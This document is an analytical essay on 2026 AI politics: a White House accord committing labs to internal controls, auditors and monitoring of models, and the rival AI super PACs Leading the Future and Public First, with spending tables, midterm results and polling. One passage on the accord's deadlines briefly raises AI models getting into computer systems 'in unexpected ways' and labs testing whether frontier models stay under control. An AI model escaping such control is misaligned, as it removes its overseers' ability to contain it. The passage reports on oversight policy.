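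One poll can't show that the campaign backfired, because it measures concern at only one time, and measuring a change requires asking the same question before and after. Even a clear rise could have several causes. Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay in the same few weeks, and the break-in at Hugging Face had been in the news since July. Perhaps 70% would have been worried even if the administration had said nothing. The only good way to find out would be to show the administration's posts to a random half of a sample and then compare the level of concern in the two halves.

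A national average may also be the wrong measure of the campaign's success. The adviser wrote the memo with Trump in mind, and the campaign's main audience may have been Republican legislators considering support for an AI bill. If the campaign made ten of them nervous about being seen with effective altruists, it could have succeeded even as public concern kept rising. Forlini reports a fear that the attacks would break up the emerging bipartisan agreement, which would hurt safety advocates more than losing a few points in a poll.

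The attention also had some benefits for the movement. Robinson, who has an interest in presenting the movement favorably, said that people were "curious to learn about us now" and pointed to attendance at the New York conference as a sign of recovery after the Bankman-Fried scandal.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, five days after Axios published extracts from the memo, Amodei sat down with Trump and other technology executives at the White House. He signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" along with Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the four things each company agreed to have:

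- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including on cyber, biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team to make sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor to assess them;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law, but set no penalties and left open who would choose the auditors and what standards the auditors would apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies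 were "going to police themselves". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

The accord covers part of Amodei's first step and none of the other two. An outside auditor might visit once a year, while Amodei wanted evaluators to be permanently present. Nobody agreed to slow down. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework" and thought it was at least better than each company grading its own. Regular meetings between rivals to set standards also resemble what Ferguson had found suspicious two weeks earlier, and an accord with the president does not exempt anyone from antitrust law.

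Anthropic gave up little by signing, and refusing would have hurt the company ahead of its share sale. The Financial Times reported the same day that the company's prospectus warned investors of existential risks to humanity. After the meeting, Amodei agreed with Trump that "whoever wins AI wins", then added that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Trump was not serious about those risks.

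Trump also told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, because "it's not artificial". Safety advocates had for years used "superintelligence" to describe the kind of AI they feared.

On December 3 the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company has until December 31 to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

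These commitments are modest, but unlike September's slogans, they address the kind of failure that happened at Hugging Face. Finding auditors may be the hardest part, because few organisations know how to test whether a frontier model is under control. METR and Redwood are two that do, so some companies may meet the White House's deadline by hiring people from the network that Sacks calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

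## Rival AI super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections

Dario Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both signed the White House accord in September 2026, but they funded rival super PAC networks in that year's elections. Brockman was a main donor to Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules to override state AI laws. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stricter rules and whose parent group had received $20 million from Anthropic. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them.

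### A model borrowed from crypto

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a copy of Fairshake, a super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. According to HR NEWS (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, Fairshake builds a very large fund, uses part of it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and spends the rest supporting allies and potential allies in both parties. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two strategists, used to be Fairshake's spokesperson.

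The method works mainly by deterring other politicians. If the network defeats one legislator who wrote an AI law, others may decide that writing one isn't worth the trouble, and the network never has to spend money against them. Appearing well funded therefore helps the network. Leading the Future announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025, but its super PACs reported $50.8 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The larger figure may include pledges and money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

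Leading the Future passes its money to two other super PACs that buy the advertisements: Think Big, which handles Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which handles Republicans. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists transfers of $5 million to each in December 2025 and again in February. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported another $10 million to each in the second quarter. To find out who paid for a Think Big advertisement, a voter has to look up two sets of filings, but the donors are disclosed. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Brockman and his wife Anna gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future had raised by the end of March.

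It is harder to find out who received the money. In May the Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan watchdog, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were hiding their suppliers behind shell companies. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations that registered on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Campaigns often buy advertising through intermediaries, so this does not prove a violation, but it prevents the public from seeing who made the advertisements.

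### Public First and its undisclosed donors

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. They copied its use of a separate super PAC for each party. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values supports Republicans. A third super PAC, also called Public First, passes money along. Their parent is Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. It had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

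Much of this money is harder to trace than Leading the Future's. By the end of September, Public First Action had supplied about three-quarters of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised, according to Transformer, and the public record does not show where the nonprofit got the money. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, Transformer found this ironic for a group that campaigns for transparency from AI companies. Leading the Future also has a secretive nonprofit, but that is a poor excuse for a group whose main demand is disclosure.

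Published estimates of Anthropic's share also differ. Scripps News reported that the company had provided half of the $80 million. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, which would make its share a quarter. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists another $3.15 million under Anthropic's name, but that money came from personal gifts by Amodei and five employees.

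According to The Intercept, Anthropic gave its money on the condition that nobody spend it on elections. The condition has a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for a nonprofit's lobbying and research, the nonprofit can spend other donors' money on campaigns.

A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, entered the midterms in June with the stated aim of opposing industry networks like Leading the Future. It spent more than $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican candidate in Montana, and both lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report.

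### Advertisements that left out AI

Many of the super PACs' advertisements did not mention AI. American Mission's first advertisement praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "Trump conservative" and referred only to "promoting American technology investment" in the race with China (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Public First supported Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, and Wieder, in *'I got crushed'*, describes an advertisement for her that quoted Trump's praise. Another, for Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon, was about drug companies and local jobs.

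This makes sense if a network wants an ally in Congress, since any message that helps elect the ally serves that goal. But it makes the election results a poor guide to public opinion on AI policy, because a Utah Republican who voted for Maloy on Trump's recommendation was not expressing a view about audits of frontier models.

### The New York primary

Alex Bores, the state Assembly member who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's first target. He ran in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat of retiring Rep. Jerry Nadler. Think Big spent about $8 million against him, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $15 million for him. On June 23 Bores lost to fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher had 39.1%, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg 11%.

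Bores had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also spent $10 million promoting Lasher. Together with Think Big's money, that gave Lasher's side about $18 million in outside help to Bores's $15 million. Comparing only the AI money may therefore make the attack on Bores look more effective than it was.

Lasher also had the endorsements of Nadler, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul. In a Democratic primary, where party labels cannot help voters choose, an endorsement from Nadler, the retiring congressman, could easily make a four-point difference, and so could $8 million of hostile advertising. The election result alone cannot separate the two effects, though a poll comparing similar voters who had and had not seen the advertisements might.

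The advertisements may even have helped Bores. Many observers told The Intercept that the attacks gave him the chance to run as an enemy of the AI industry. Bores, who has an obvious reason to agree, said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The advertisements probably did make him better known, but they may still have lost him votes.

Leading the Future faced a backlash after the victory. Public First Action's organisers attributed their surge in donations to anger about attacks on candidates who favored regulation. Brockman dropped a planned gift of another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected strongly, according to NDTV Profit. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

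### Why the published totals differ

The networks' own spending totals are much larger than those in federal records. The federal figures usually cover "independent expenditures", which are payments for messages that support or oppose a particular federal candidate. They leave out staff, general campaigning about AI, and state elections. For example, they would not include the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida. They would also leave out the $3 million that Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported the group had sent to a Florida state committee by April.

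Adding the receipts of Think Big and Leading the Future also makes the network look much richer than it is, because it counts the same money twice. Think Big had raised $25 million by mid-October, but $24.5 million of that came from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

The Intercept counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks combined. That equals the sum of TechCrunch's figure of $27.4 million for Leading the Future's primary spending and Citation Needed's figure of $23.3 million for Public First's spending up to October 22, when Public First had spent almost nothing on the general election.

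Sources give at least four different figures for what Leading the Future's side spent on the Senate race in South Carolina. It supported Darline Graham, a Republican appointed in July to replace her late brother, Lindsey Graham. American Mission and a newer committee, Building the Future, paid for the campaign, so news reports that named only American Mission missed about half of the money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) counted $4.8 million from the two committees together. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which includes reports up to late November, gives $5.2 million.

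| Spending | Amount | Source and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, all races | $37.3 million | Citation Needed: independent expenditures to November 22 |
| | At least $54 million | NDTV Profit: the network's total |
| Public First, all races | $23.3 million | Citation Needed: independent expenditures to October 22 |
| | More than $63 million | NDTV Profit: the group's own figure |
| Support for Bores | $13.2 million | Citation Needed: to October 22 |
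| | $15.0 million | Transformer: to December 1 |
| Support for Graham | $2.5 million | Transformer: Building the Future only |
| | $4.1 million | NDTV Profit: soon after the election |
| | $4.8 million | Miller and colleagues: both committees |
| | $5.2 million | Citation Needed: both committees, to November 22 |

Bores's race was over in June, so the later date does not explain the $1.8 million gap in the figures for him. The two trackers may treat amended or overlapping reports differently. Independent expenditures do not account for most of Public First's $63 million. The group gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047, but that is a small part of the rest.

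### 41 of 48 and 10 of 17

In an early count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won in November (85%), as did 10 of the 17 that Public First supported (59%). Two of the 48 races, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, had not been called, so Leading the Future's figure could still change slightly.

These percentages are not a meaningful comparison because the two networks did not back similar candidates in similar places. Suppose each network supported 14 candidates with an even chance of winning, and seven of them won. If Leading the Future also supported 34 candidates who could not lose, and Public First supported three, the networks would have their actual records of 41 of 48 and 10 of 17, even if neither had changed any votes.

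Leading the Future backed many likely winners. In May it announced support for Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, whom Fox News described as the frontrunners in their Republican Senate primaries. In Texas, American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that both won more than half the vote in their primaries and avoided a run-off, so neither race was close.

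Leading the Future's candidates did much worse in competitive races. Most of them lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relayed a WIRED report. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Flint lost in Montana and Laurie Buckhout lost in North Carolina after American Mission spent more than $500,000 supporting each of them.

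But these losses are weak evidence that AI money hurt anyone, because Republicans did badly in general in 2026. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026) attributes the Democratic victory to the war in Iran and rising fuel prices. The main Republican super PAC also put $5 million into Graham's race, according to CBS News' *GOP super PAC pours $5 million into Darline Graham's South Carolina Senate*, and few would take her defeat as evidence that Republican money hurts candidates.

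The same wave hurt Public First. In Florida's 25th district, it spent about $1.6 million supporting Scott Singer and attacking another Republican, Daniel Franzese. Singer lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Jared Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported in the primaries. This was about as close as the two networks came to a direct contest in the general election, and party affiliation probably decided the race.

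In Oklahoma, Defending Our Values spent $808,300 supporting Hern, whom Leading the Future also backed for the Senate, so a win or loss would count the same way in both networks' records.

Public First has a better claim to have made a difference in North Carolina, where Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly survived a primary challenge in March. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $1.6 million supporting her, and a modest amount of money can decide a close primary with few voters. Her opponent, Nida Allam, was a progressive, so the spending may also have reduced goodwill toward the safety side on the left. Bores's defeat is only one loss out of 17 in the group's win rate, but he accounted for more than half of its independent expenditures up to late October.

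By the autumn, both networks had mostly stopped buying advertisements. The Intercept found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future argued, correctly, that money has more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates, but The Intercept suggested that the industry had also noticed how much the public disliked data centers. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in late October, which suggests it doubted that more advertising would help.

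### What voters were worried about

Few campaigns discussed AI in 2024, but 2026 exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

The first question, however, combined two subjects. A voter angry about her electricity bill and a voter who fears human extinction could both have called "AI and data centers" a major factor. People also tend to agree that an issue is important when a pollster names it. The poll result therefore does not contradict HR NEWS's report that AI did not rank high among the issues that decided people's votes. A better test would ask voters to name their most important issue without offering a list.

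Most of the visible political activity was about costs and jobs. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers, according to NDTV Profit. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used unease about data centers to defeat Republican incumbents. In a Fox News poll that spring, 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. Only 38% thought it hurt people's daily lives, while 33% thought it helped.

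Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia raised catastrophic risk in his victory speech, saying that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning that their own AI "risks human extinction". He used the warning as evidence against those leaders rather than as a reason to test dangerous models. The Politico poll on extinction risk suggests that many voters share the fear, but it doesn't show that they voted because of it.

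Concern about AI may also be becoming more partisan. In November 2025, the Pew Research Center found that Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By May 2026, Fox News found that Democrats and independents were much more likely to say AI hurts than helps, while a majority of Republicans supported AI.

This would be bad news for safety advocates, who have relied on support from both parties. But Pew and Fox asked different questions, so some of the change could come from the wording. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. That question described the drawback only in general terms. Fewer people might agree if it named a specific drawback, such as a delayed cancer drug or a fall in their pension.

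### Allies or shared opponents

Two of the new House members, both supported by Public First, have already written AI laws. Wiener won in California, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, won in Colorado. Only Wiener is known mainly for trying to prevent catastrophes, and a legislator who cares a great deal about discrimination may not want audits of frontier developers.

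The larger group of new Democrats who campaigned against technology companies owes the safety groups even less. Many of them won on the issues of electricity bills and jobs. Representative Greg Casar, who already wants to pause advanced AI, said the new majority must protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", a group that includes Anthropic's Amodei. Politicians who win by attacking AI companies may support a rule that Anthropic proposed, but they will not want to be seen with its lobbyists.

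There are also signs of movement among Republicans. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues that the party's talk of beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". An anonymous Republican strategist in the same business complained that the party had failed to explain how its policies would help ordinary people. Both were criticising the party's message, though, which it could change without changing its position on regulation.

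Donalds came out in favor of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors oppose, after the network had spent $2 million on him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom it also supported heavily, wants federal "guardrails". The network also supported Jay Obernolte, whose FRONTIER Act would put new duties on frontier developers but would also override many state laws, which is the network's top priority.

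These cases suggest that safety advocates could win votes from politicians the other side helped elect, if they are willing to bargain over state laws, and that campaign money buys less obedience than either network's donors may have hoped. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of angry voters than of pro-AI spending. Jacquez is not a neutral observer, but Donalds seems to have also concluded that angry voters were the greater risk.

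Leading the Future may not need the candidates it backs to obey it. Its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so the industry can protect itself by persuading enough senators to do nothing. The super PAC's choice of safe seats therefore looks smarter than its critics allow, because a senator from Louisiana or Oklahoma may stay in office for decades and can help block a bill without giving a speech about AI.

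Groups with a shared opponent can still block a bill together, as the defeat of the moratorium on state AI laws showed. To pass one, safety groups would need to offer the coalition's new members something on electricity costs or jobs in exchange for support for testing and audits. Neither Public First nor the campaigns against data centers have announced such a deal so far.

### Anthropic's money and the capture charge

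David Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before it gave any money to Public First Action. The donation made his charge more plausible in one respect, because a company that helps elect legislators can expect more access to them when they settle a rule's details than a company that only argues for the rule. Those details could include a threshold that narrowly exempts a donor or an audit requirement that its existing staff can already meet.

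Public First's secrecy about its donors makes this harder to check. If Anthropic supplied a quarter of the $80 million, other donors supplied about $60 million, and most of their names are not public. Some could be investors in Anthropic or people who would profit from the tighter chip export controls that Public First supports, or the donors could have no financial stake at all. Public First could address the question by publishing their names.

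The known donors include Amodei and his employees, who own shares in Anthropic. The company is about to go public, so their gifts could serve their financial interests as well as their beliefs. But Transformer also lists $500,000 from someone at the University of California, $250,000 from an employee of Google DeepMind and $5,000 from an employee of OpenAI. The last two work for Anthropic's competitors, so they seem more likely to be worried about AI than to be seeking profit from a scheme to protect Anthropic.

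Leading the Future's donors have commercial interests too, so it makes more sense to judge the policies than the donors. So far the elections have produced little evidence of regulatory capture. Public First says it wants transparency rules that would apply to Anthropic, and it opposes overriding state laws that already do. Neither position gives Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI or Google. Public First's support for export controls is more suspicious, but many people in both parties support them for military reasons. The charge of capture would be much stronger if legislators Public First helped elect wrote an approval requirement that Anthropic could meet quickly and its rivals could not.

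The money also hurts safety advocates, regardless of whether the rules they support are good. Before 2026, a legislator could support an AI safety bill because worried scientists had asked her to. Now her opponent can say she is doing a favor for a company preparing to go public. Without large donors, safety groups probably could not have matched Leading the Future, and Bores would have had a much harder race. But the groups could have named those donors, as Leading the Future's super PACs mostly did.
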